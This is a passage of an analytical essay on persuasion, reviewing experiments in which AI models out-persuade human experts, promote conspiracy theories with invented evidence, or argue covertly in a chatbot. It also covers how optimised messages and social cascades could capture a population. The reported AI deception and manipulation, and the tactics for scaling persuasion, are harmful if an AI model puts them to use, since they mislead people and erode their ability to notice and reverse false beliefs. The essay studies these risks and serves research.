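| Ignoring better uses of the same resources | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Expecting chance events to even out | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The course's effects on the first four errors were larger than 0.8 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on the last one, the *gambler's fallacy*, perhaps because the question was so easy that students had little room to improve. The trained students still gave fairly high scores to two arguments that deserved them, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

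The lasting benefit is less certain than the table suggests. Students chose their own classes, only 28 of those who still responded after 16 months had taken the course, and a single question measured each error. The later questions also had the same format as the earlier ones, so a former student who spots a sunk cost in a questionnaire may still sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive.

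### Appearance, belief and action

An error can still affect what people do after they stop believing it. Someone who knows the Müller-Lyer illusion well may well choose wrongly if they have to grab the longer of two finned sticks at a glance. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study in which both doctors' and patients' preferences between treatments changed when the researchers described the results as death rates instead of survival rates. Any doctor knows that 90 percent survival means 10 percent mortality. Most would presumably correct themselves if they saw both descriptions, but they have to decide after seeing only one.

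Errors such as throwing good money after bad persist in people who accept the rule against them. Bishop and colleagues write that none of the thousands of students they have taught ever publicly refused to commit to the rules in easy cases. The same students then broke the rules in harder cases without noticing. They held a mistaken belief about the particular case, and gave it up, often with some embarrassment, when someone pointed out its resemblance to the easy ones. Errors like this are unlikely to last long among people who can and do correct one another.

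Of these errors, only the visual illusions clearly look just as strong to someone who knows the correct answer. Repetition can shift people's answers a little even when they know the truth, but it can shift them more when they don't. A false belief is most likely to survive where people have no independent way to check it. They have no such check for ideas about what is worth living for, as they have a ruler for the lines in an illusion. Someone who suspected that such an idea appealed to them for a bad reason would still have to decide whether it was wrong, and might have little to go on except how right it seemed.

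## How many people a persuader can move

A persuader can answer objections, explain a claim, and choose which facts to mention, so a skilled one might move people whom no fixed drawing or repeated slogan would. Several recent experiments measure how much persuaders can move people. Most use AI as the persuader, partly because a machine can hold thousands of conversations under the same conditions.

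### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

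The table shows how many points further AI moved people than each kind of human persuader did.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| World championship debaters | 56 | 6.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

The experts could prepare in advance and win cash bonuses, and a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. Compared with the control group, talking to a canvasser moved people about 7 points, and talking to AI moved them about 13 or 14.

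The researchers then gave some of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. This gap is smaller than 6.0, but coaching had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness, so the difference may be due to chance. The AI normally sent 294 words at a time in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words after a pause of a minute and a half, as a debater might manage, it did no better than the coached debaters.

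The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the AI won by doing something ordinary much faster, and nothing in the results suggests that it had found a hidden weakness in human minds.

The fourth experiment measured action by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised average donations by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence. A change in attitude is a poor guide to who will act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, found that the conversations that changed attitudes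 most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Supplying information helped change attitudes but apparently not behaviour.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

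### Why an average shift is not a susceptible share

An average shift of 14 points could come from nearly everyone moving a little or from a minority moving a lot. The table gives three imaginary populations with that average shift. The last two columns show how many people would cross the midpoint of 50 if everyone had started at 40 or at 10.

| Effect of the conversation | Share moved towards the persuader | Cross over from 40 | Cross over from 10 |
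|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 14 points | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 28% move 50 points, the rest don't move | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 60% move 30 points, 40% move 10 points the other way | 60% | 60% | 0% |

Real people may be closest to the second population. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people how strongly they agreed with a claim after each message from an AI persuader, and used a program to sort 84 of them into two groups. One group of 44 people ended up only about 4 points closer to the AI's side on a 100-point scale. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The average across all 84 was about 23 points, which is far from the result for either group. However, a program of this kind splits any data into groups, so there may be no sharp line between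 people who can be persuaded and people who can't.

Economists have a more direct measure for yes-or-no outcomes. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, divide people into those who would say yes without the message, those who say yes only because of it, and those who say no either way. The *persuasion rate* leaves out the first group, since a message can't convert people who already agree. If a share *a* would say yes without the message and a share *b* says yes after it, the rate is

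(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

If a message raises support from 60 to 70 percent, it has persuaded 10 of every 40 people who would otherwise have said no, a rate of 25 percent.

The formula assumes that the message puts nobody off. If it might put some people off, 25 percent is only the minimum. The message could have won over all 40 opponents and driven away 30 of the 60 supporters, which would also leave 70 percent in favour. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message, so the totals alone can't show which happened. Published rates can also be too high. Jun and Lee's earlier *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) calculated minimum rates for several studies of voter turnout, and these were lower than the rates other economists had reported.

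Hackenburg and colleagues also report a figure closer to the share of people who are susceptible. Of the people who initially opposed the stance, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders. About half of the opponents still didn't support it after talking to AI, the most effective persuader in the experiment.

The 48 percent probably overstates how many people the AI converted, because some opponents would have given a different answer the second time anyway. The paper's main text compares the figure with the one for human persuaders but not with the one for the control group. If 10 of every 100 opponents would have crossed over after a neutral chat, and the AI deterred none of them, it converted 38 of the other 90, or about 42 percent. The figure also includes people who moved from 45 to 55 but not those who moved from 5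 to 45, so it leaves out some people whose opinions changed.

Another experiment did include a control group. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot argue with Americans about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot argued against each person's earlier view. After one openly persuasive conversation, the share of people on the chatbot's side was 21 percentage points higher than in the control group. Anyone the chatbot pushed away would have lowered this figure, so the conversation brought at least about a fifth of people to its side. This is a large effect for one conversation, but far short of moving nearly everyone.

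Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI had an advantage over human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups they checked, so the advantage probably doesn't come from one unusually suggestible kind of participant. But each subgroup's result is also an average, so every subgroup could contain many people whom neither AI nor humans can move.

These shares also don't measure how many people a single input can move. The AI wrote a different conversation for each person and answered that person's objections, so its results are partly evidence for the tailored claim, that each person has some input that works on them. The inputs may still have had a lot in common. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others found that AI was 27 percent more persuasive when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence than with basic instructions, and that tailoring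 messages to individuals mattered much less than many people had feared. This makes it more plausible that one set of arguments could work on many people, at least on policy questions.

Whether more conversations would convert the other half depends on whether the same people resist each time. If each conversation had an independent 48 percent chance of converting anyone still opposed, and nobody changed back, five conversations would convert 96 percent of opponents. If the same people always resisted, the total would stay at 48 percent. Since most of the effect fades within months, a persuader would also have to work fast or keep returning to the people already converted.

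### Did humans evolve to resist persuasion?

Many scientists think people evolved to be hard to persuade. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) start from a conflict of interest between listeners and speakers. A listener wants true and useful information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect, which a lie may do just as well. If listeners lost more from lies than they gained from the truth, they would do better to stop listening. Since people rely heavily on what others tell them, they must have fairly good mechanisms for deciding whom and what to believe, which the paper calls *epistemic vigilance*.

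People can be vigilant and still trust each other a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare this to a crowd, where people walk close together without fear because each keeps half an eye on the others. They also dispute a well-known experiment that seemed to show that people believe whatever they hear until they have time to reject it. Participants read invented facts about foreign words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and a signal told them whether each was true or false. If something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. But they had no reason to care whether these statements were true. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

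Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that vigilance evolved to let people accept more information. A chimpanzee will usually ignore a person who points to something, he said, because chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another. Humans can listen because they can check what they are told. On this view, people should change their minds when they hear a good argument, and Mercier thinks that people today more often reject what is true than accept what is false. He isn't worried about persuasive AI because the internet already holds far more articles than anyone will read, and he thinks the scarce resource is attention.

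The evolutionary argument doesn't rule out an exploit that could move nearly everyone. Listening has to benefit people on average, but it can still occasionally be disastrous. And natural selection can only produce defences against tricks that people's ancestors encountered, so it could not have produced one against a sequence of words that nobody had ever spoken.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that conversational AI may be a trick of this new kind, even when nobody intends it to deceive. A person who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually studied it, and a person who patiently helps a stranger gives up time to do so. An AI's fluency and patience are real but take it almost no effort, so they are much weaker evidence that it is right. It also has no obvious reason to sell anything, which removes a common cause for suspicion. Maynard adds that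 people learn much of their vigilance, as when they came to distrust advertising, so they might learn to discount these signals too.

The experiments support Mercier's point about attention. Besides studying open conversations, Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week test in which a chatbot slipped in arguments about basic income whenever a user's question gave it a natural opening. They chose basic income because it touches on jobs, money and AI, and they added site features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. The chatbot still raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never saw it mentioned. Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, about a tenth of the 0.36 from one open conversation.

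Lack of attention doesn't fully explain this, because the researchers estimate that the effect on people who received the arguments was still only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users were also somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Vigilance seems to have limited the effect, though a passing mention of a policy is also a much weaker argument than a whole conversation about it.

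The open conversations are harder to interpret. Mercier expects people to respond to good arguments, and these AIs supplied dozens of reasons, so the 48 percent of opponents who changed sides don't necessarily count against him. The result is a problem for him mainly if bad reasons work as well as good ones, and participants were in fact poor at noticing which claims were false.

Maynard's idea gets mixed support. The slowed-down AI was still fluent, patient and apparently disinterested, yet it only tied with the coached debaters. If those qualities were enough to bypass human defences, it should have won. The researchers detected no difference between human and AI persuaders once they accounted for the number of claims. A narrower version of the idea fits the data better. A person who could produce 37 relevant facts in a quarter of an hour would probably be an expert, so listeners may treat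 that many facts as a sign of expertise, even though an AI can produce them on any topic.

### Why persuasive messages are hard to find

Vigilance is one possible reason why no known message persuades nearly everyone. Another is that such a message might exist but be very hard to find. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, analyses this difficulty for *informational persuasion*, which means choosing which facts to tell someone. The persuader wants the listener to believe a conclusion *E* with at least probability *p*. The problem is to decide whether any selection *R* of the available facts achieves this:

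P(*E* | *R*) ≥ *p*

Choosing which facts to present is difficult because each one can change what the others imply. Suppose a lawyer's client was near a burgled house at ten at night, carrying a bag from the corner shop. The bag suggests an innocent errand. If the jury learns that the shop closed at nine, the bag looks like a prop. If they also learn that the client works there, it looks innocent again. So the lawyer can't judge each fact separately, and with 50 facts there are about a million billion possible selections.

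Wojtowicz concludes that informational persuasion is *NP-complete*. This means that it is quick to check whether a given selection of information persuades, but a method that always found such a selection quickly could also be used to solve many other problems that computer scientists believe have no quick solution.

His proof has a gap. It translates a known hard puzzle into a persuasion problem, but every fact in the translation is compatible with the conclusion, so the persuader can simply report them all. The theorem is still true, because another hard puzzle, called *set cover*, works instead. Suppose there are *m* facts, and the conclusion is true in *m* equally likely situations, each of which a different fact rules out. It is false in one more situation that no fact rules out, and in several others, called doubts, that are each *m* times as likely. Each fact also rules out some of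 the doubts. If the persuader uses *r* facts and they remove every doubt, the listener believes the conclusion with probability

(*m* − *r*) / (*m* − *r* + 1)

If ten facts are available and the persuader can remove every doubt with four of them, the probability is 6/7, or 86 percent. If it takes eight, the probability is only 2/3, and if even one doubt remains, it stays below a half. The persuader therefore has to solve the set cover puzzle of removing all the doubts with as few facts as possible.

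The gap in difficulty between finding an argument and checking it may explain why people accept arguments they could have worked out for themselves from public information, and why law, advertising and politics employ so many clever people. But the theorem is about the worst case, and some persuasion is easy. For example, someone who wants a medicine to look effective can report only the trials with the best results. The listener in the model also never wonders what the persuader left out, though a vigilant person would.

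A shared exploit is harder to find than a message for one listener because it has to work on nearly everyone, and each new listener can rule out messages that worked on all the others. The theorem doesn't cover exploits that work without giving information, which might be easier or harder to find.

Cheaper computing does little for a persuader who tries every combination of facts. Each extra fact doubles the number of combinations, so cutting the cost of computing a thousandfold lets the persuader consider only about ten more facts for the same money. In practice, persuaders don't need the best message, and they can improve a decent one by trial and error. AI makes new versions very cheap to write, so the main expense is testing whether they work, which usually requires real people.

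That cost may fall too. The Decoder reports that further training made AI models more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because records of which conversations worked could help train persuasion models. A persuader might also practise on simulated people. Moore and colleagues built a simulated listener that tracks several connected beliefs and updates them after each message. An AI judge rated its behaviour 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for an ordinary language model playing the part. Seeming human to a judge is much easier than predicting what would change a particular person's mind. But if simulated listeners became accurate, a persuader could test a message on millions of them before showing it to anyone, much as researchers tested their image changes on a classifier.

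No experiment has tested an input that someone optimised over a long period to move everyone towards one conclusion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, volunteers had short conversations about ten separate policies with models given a general instruction to provide information. Velez and colleagues' test lasted eight weeks, but the chatbot had no special training in persuasion and stayed discreet. It also argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed some people towards basic income and others away from it. A persuader who wanted to win over a population would push everyone the same way, learn from each failure and have years to do it.

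## Telling a good argument from a shared exploit

A message that persuades nearly everyone who hears it may be a good argument or a shared exploit, and the number of people it persuades doesn't show which. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number convinces almost everyone who follows it. Almost everyone seeing the Müller-Lyer figure for the first time is also convinced, wrongly, that its two equal lines differ in length.

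Agreement is good evidence when people make mistakes independently. Suppose ten people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and all ten say yes. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and their mistakes are independent, the odds that yes is right are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If a shared flaw makes them all err together, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, whether we ask one of them or eight billion people with the same flaw.

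The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point about attitudes to time. People would rather have had a great pain in the past than face a lesser one in the future. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) quotes Parfit's observation that evolution would have given everyone this attitude even if it weren't justified. So the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified, though it might be.

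### Every argument works through some architecture

Good arguments and exploits both depend on some feature of the listener's mind. Even Euclid's proof convinces you only because of how your brain works, and no argument could move Carroll's Tortoise because it lacked the ability to draw conclusions. This dependence alone is therefore not a serious objection to an argument.

Kahane explains what an objection of this kind needs. It has two premises:

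1. A certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth.

If both are true, the belief is unjustified. The first premise alone doesn't discredit a belief, because every belief has a cause. Kahane gives the example of a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease made Marx think about alienation, he may then have found good reasons for his views. The disease would discredit them only if it explained them so fully that good reasons played no part. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. An explanation of why a competent mathematician believes a theorem is incomplete if it leaves out her grasp of the reasons for it, and the same may be true of some moral beliefs.

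Even a successful objection shows only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. If someone believes it is raining because of a coin toss, they have no good reason to think so, but the toss isn't evidence that it is dry.

### Sensitivity to the truth

Kahane also describes a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would admire the opposite just as much. Her admiration says nothing about her son because it doesn't depend on what he does. The same test applies to an argument: would it still persuade people if its conclusion were false? The answer can be written as a ratio:

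P(people accept the conclusion | it is true) / P(people accept the conclusion | it is false)

If 95 percent of people would accept the conclusion whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their acceptance is no evidence for it. If 95 percent would accept it when true and 5 percent when false, the ratio is 19. Someone who was 50 percent confident in the conclusion and then learned that a randomly chosen listener had accepted it should become 95 percent confident.

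The test needs adjusting for mathematics, because Euclid's conclusion could not have been false. Instead, one can ask whether people who judge proofs in the same way would also accept false claims of a similar kind. A student who accepts Euclid's proof might also accept a fake proof that 1 equals 2, which hides a division by zero. If so, the student's agreement is poor evidence that Euclid is right.

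As Kahane points out, calling a moral belief off track presupposes that there is a moral truth to track. Someone who denies that there is such a truth can't use the test on values, at least in this form.

Nobody can measure the ratio for a single new idea, but four rougher checks give some indication of it.

### Could the same method sell the opposite?

Swapping the fins in the Müller-Lyer figure makes the other line look longer, although neither line has changed. The fins can therefore support either conclusion about which line is longer, whereas a ruler gives the same answer however the fins are arranged.

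*Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, divides methods of persuasion into symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side, and asymmetric weapons, which work better for the side that is right. Documentaries are symmetric because a health agency can make a moving one about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least under ideal conditions, because sound reasoning from true premises can only prove true things.

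Conversations with AI at first seemed to favour the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers describe a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it, then discuss it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to answer each person's own evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. Both results hold in the corrected data on 2,044 believers, which the researchers released in September 2026. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could hardly move such people, because conspiracy theories satisfy a need for control or certainty. According to *EXPERT REACTION*, from the science news site Scimex, a fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims true and none false.

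These experiments had the AI argue against the theories but never for them, so they couldn't show whether truth had given it an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, almost 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for or against the theory and was allowed to invent evidence. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About 91 percent of the theories were false, yet participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted them.

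Truth did have some advantages. The AI moved 16 percent of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but only 7 percent when it argued for one. In a later experiment, people also wrote imaginary social media posts. Hearing the case against a theory changed what they said they would share much more than hearing the case for it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. In about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead.

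Conspiracy theories are hard to mark right or wrong, so *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser instructed to defend a particular answer. In one experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time.

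The first two rows of the table show how often these advisers changed people's minds. The other two give statistical estimates for AI advisers across four experiments. The last column is the share of persuaded people who would end up with the right answer if advisers were right half the time.

| Adviser | Success when right | Success when wrong | Persuaded people who end up right |
|---|---|---|---|
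| Another participant | 65% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 55% |
| AI, listener 50% confident | 83% | 82% | 50% |
| AI, listener 90% confident | 77% | 60% | 56% |

Being persuaded by another participant was therefore modest evidence that the new answer was right, and being persuaded by AI was very weak evidence. Being right made the AI more persuasive only when listeners were already confident, probably because unconfident listeners knew too little to spot a false argument. GPT-5's 15-point advantage from being right could be due to chance, and so could the difference between that advantage and the human advisers'.

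Some of the human advantage may also have come from human advisers being bad at lying. They succeeded least often, just 26 percent of the time, when they had to defend a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves. Their listeners may have noticed the lack of conviction as much as the weak argument.

Some falsehoods were hard even for AI to defend. If a sourdough starter doubles every day for ten days, it reaches half its final size on day 9. AI advisers told to argue for day 5 gave up in 54 percent of conversations. Across all the questions, advisers defending a true answer gave up in only one of 1,467 conversations. Arithmetic that a listener can follow is about the closest thing in these experiments to Alexander's asymmetric weapon.

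The result of this check depends on how broadly one describes the method. A description as broad as "talking to people" covers ways to persuade someone of anything, while one as narrow as the exact words of Euclid's proof covers support for only one theorem. A useful description has to be somewhere in between, such as "listing facts that the listener can't verify".

A method can also favour one conclusion for reasons unrelated to truth. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told a newer model, GPT-5.2, to promote conspiracy theories, it usually argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Its developer's safeguards probably explain this, and a developer could instead train a model to refuse to defend the truth. Human nature can have the same effect. Hardly anyone could persuade people to stop caring especially about their own pain. But two philosophers quoted by Kahane point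 out that evolution would have made people care about it whether or not they had a special reason to.

### Does assent survive an explanation?

If people give up a conclusion once they understand how someone persuaded them of it, they probably had little other reason to believe it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came close to testing this. After an AI promoted a conspiracy theory to them, participants read that it might have invented evidence, then talked to a second AI that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In a later experiment, one participant began 49 percent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The first AI raised this to 99 percent, and the second lowered it to 10 percent.

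In the fourth experiment, people whom the AI had argued out of a theory went through the same procedure, and the change in their beliefs lasted. The check therefore separated the two kinds of persuasion quite well. But the second AI offered rebuttals as well as an explanation, so the results don't show what an explanation alone would do.

It is also odd that belief fell below its starting point, because an advocate's lies are not evidence that a theory is false. The rebuttals may justify some of the extra fall. The extra fall did little harm here because most of the theories were false, but a dishonest persuader could discredit a true idea the same way, by arguing for it with obvious lies and letting someone expose them.

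Some errors pass this check, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion. Good beliefs can fail it if someone offers a convincing but irrelevant explanation, as with Marx's skin disease.

Explanations can also discredit too much. Many people think it's wrong to push one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead. The philosopher Joshua Greene suggests that people evolved a strong aversion to close-up violence but had no time to evolve one to modern, indirect ways of killing. Peter Singer, another philosopher, takes this as a reason to distrust the intuition against pushing. Kahane replies that evolution also shaped many of the values that Greene and Singer would want to keep. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a value, people may have to give up far more than this one intuition, so the explanation doesn't single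 it out as a mistake.

### Is there an independent way to check?

A ruler can settle whether the Müller-Lyer lines are equal because it doesn't rely on the part of vision that the fins mislead. Jones and colleagues tested how much people depend on outside checks of this kind. In an experiment with 420 students, an AI adviser was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. For the last conversation, the researchers chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

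| | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answers | 67% gave in | 21% gave in |
| Students who did not | 38% gave in | 48% gave in |

Without feedback, the students showed no sign of trusting the good adviser more than the bad one, since the difference between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. They did notice some falsehoods. When the AI disagreed with them in the earlier conversations, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. But students who had resisted its false claims didn't become warier of it later.

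Feedback made students much more cautious about the bad adviser, but it also gave the good adviser a reputation it could use to mislead them. Two thirds of the good adviser's listeners gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Checking an adviser's past claims therefore doesn't replace checking its present one.

Someone checking an argument needs to look for missing context as well as verify each fact. In the three experiments with GPT-4o, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations in which the AI's claims were most accurate. When the AI promoted a theory in these conversations, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points. It could mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

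Sometimes the facts aren't available yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes conversations with AI held within days of the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. The conversations raised trust in the official explanation of Kirk's killing but not of the attempt on Trump, perhaps because the attempt had no clear official explanation at the time.

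People do better in more ordinary conditions. Pfänder and Altay combined results from 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged news, mostly headlines. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, and they rated it higher in 298 of 303 comparisons. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for true news was above about 87 percent of the ratings for false news. People were slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, so on average they were too sceptical. They were more sceptical of news that didn't suit their politics, but Pfänder and Altay found no evidence that they were worse at telling whether it was true.

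This is consistent with the experiments in which AI promoted falsehoods as effectively as truths. People can compare a headline with what they already know, and a headline doesn't address their doubts. The AI in those experiments chose its evidence to suit each listener, invented some of it, and talked to people who were already unsure.

The headline results also don't show whether a shared exploit exists. Fact-checkers had already identified the false headlines, so the most convincing falsehoods may be missing. Most participants lived in Europe or the United States and only 2 percent lived in Africa, so the average may not hold worldwide.

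### Would a differently built reasoner agree?

A program that counts pixels measures the Müller-Lyer lines as equal, which is a good reason for people to distrust their eyes. Guppies wouldn't be a useful check, because they seem to see the illusion too. The reverse learner at the barrel would disagree with people about the next ball, but only because its own method is bad.

Ordinary language models seem to respond to persuasion differently from people, as Moore and colleagues found when models played human listeners. An argument that persuaded both would therefore be a little less likely to depend on a quirk of the human brain. But the models learned from human writing and could have picked up human mistakes. A mind less like ours would be a more independent check, but if it disagreed with us, we would find it harder to tell who was wrong.

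## From persuaded individuals to a captured population

An idea can take over a population without first persuading nearly everyone in it. People watch what others do, so the people an exploit moves can win over many others it would never have moved by itself. Misled voters can also decide a vote even when they are a minority. A population is captured only when its people also lose the means of noticing and reversing the change, but a mistaken majority can remove much of those means itself, for example by deciding what schools teach.

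### How a few people can set off many

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains riots, strikes and rumours by giving each person a *threshold*, the number or share of others who must do something before that person will do it too. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts without waiting for anyone, and someone with a threshold of 3 waits for three others. For rumours, the threshold measures credulity, because it is how many people someone must hear a story from before believing it enough to pass it on.

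Suppose ten villagers are deciding whether to follow a new prophet, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The villager with a threshold of 0 joins, which is enough for the villager with a threshold of 1. Those two are enough for the villager with a threshold of 2, and eventually all ten join. If the villager with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first villager would still join, but nobody would be willing to be second, and the prophet would have one follower.

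In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and changing one person's threshold cuts the number of rioters from 100 to one. He points out that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have joined by step *t*. Then

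*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops when the share who have joined equals the share willing to join a movement of that size.

An exploit can therefore have a large effect even if it directly converts very few people. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points. About 0.6 percent of people join unprompted, and the movement stalls at just under 1 percent. Now suppose an exploit makes everyone slightly readier to join, lowering the average threshold to 20 percent. The share who join unprompted rises only to 2.3 percent, but each step now brings in enough people to trigger the next. Membership grows from 2 percent to 4, 5, 7, 10, 15, 32, 88 and then 100 percent. An experiment that tested people one at a time would show that the exploit converted fewer than 2 in 100.

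Variation in people's thresholds can make a population easier to move in this way. Granovetter kept the average threshold of 100 people at 25 and increased the spread around it. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, at most about six people joined. Just above that, nearly everyone joined, because a wider spread creates more people with low thresholds, who join early and prompt others to follow. As the spread increased further, the number who joined fell towards half the crowd.

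Cascades are also fragile. Granovetter imagined a city whose residents' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and calculated what would happen in crowds of 100 random residents. In 37 percent of crowds nobody would start, and in another 14 percent one person would start but nobody would follow. But a persuader can keep trying. If each independent attempt had a 10 percent chance of setting off a large cascade, ten attempts would have a 65 percent chance of setting off at least one.

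The model represents people's actions rather than their beliefs, and in its simple form nobody who joins ever leaves. A villager who privately thinks the prophet is a fraud might still follow him because staying out has become dangerous. If a few such followers left, others might leave too, in what Granovetter calls a reverse bandwagon. A cascade can therefore produce a population that acts unanimously but is still far from captured, because many people know something is wrong and are waiting for others to say so.

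### Committed minorities

Granovetter's starters only have to go first, but a minority can also win by refusing to give in. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money otherwise. They saw only their own partner's choices and didn't know how large the group was.

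Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people secretly working for them, who kept using a different name. In the five groups where these committed members made up less than 25 percent of the total, they failed to establish the new name. Some people tried it, but most went back to the old one, and on average only 6 percent of the uncommitted members were using the new name in the final round. In the other five groups, the committed members made up 25 to 31 percent, and between 72 and 100 percent of the others adopted the new name. In one comparison, one more committed member was enough to turn failure into success.

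The researchers explain the jump with a model in which people remember about a dozen recent meetings and choose the name that seems most likely to match. People rarely meet members of a small minority often enough to change that choice. Once they do, each convert uses the new name with other people, who then encounter it more often.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent isn't a universal figure. Earlier theories and observations had suggested anything from 10 to 40 percent. The experiment also made switching easy, because it paid people only for agreeing and gave them no reason to care what a face was called. People could also change the name they used without changing any belief, whereas someone who thinks a new doctrine is false has a reason to resist it even when resisting harms them. The researchers calculated that a bias towards the old convention would only slightly increase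 the minority needed, but they didn't test this on people.

The hardest part of capturing a population this way may be keeping the minority committed. In the experiments described earlier, AI won over 48 percent of opponents, nearly twice the share that was enough here. But most of its effect on attitudes faded within five to ten months, whereas Centola's hired minority never wavered. An exploit that permanently moved a quarter of people might change a society more than one that moved half of them for a few months.

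### Adding up partial exploits

Several independent exploits can together reach far more people than any one of them. If five such exploits each move 60 percent of people towards the same conclusion, about 1 percent of people (0.4⁵) resist all five, and about 99 percent are moved by at least one.

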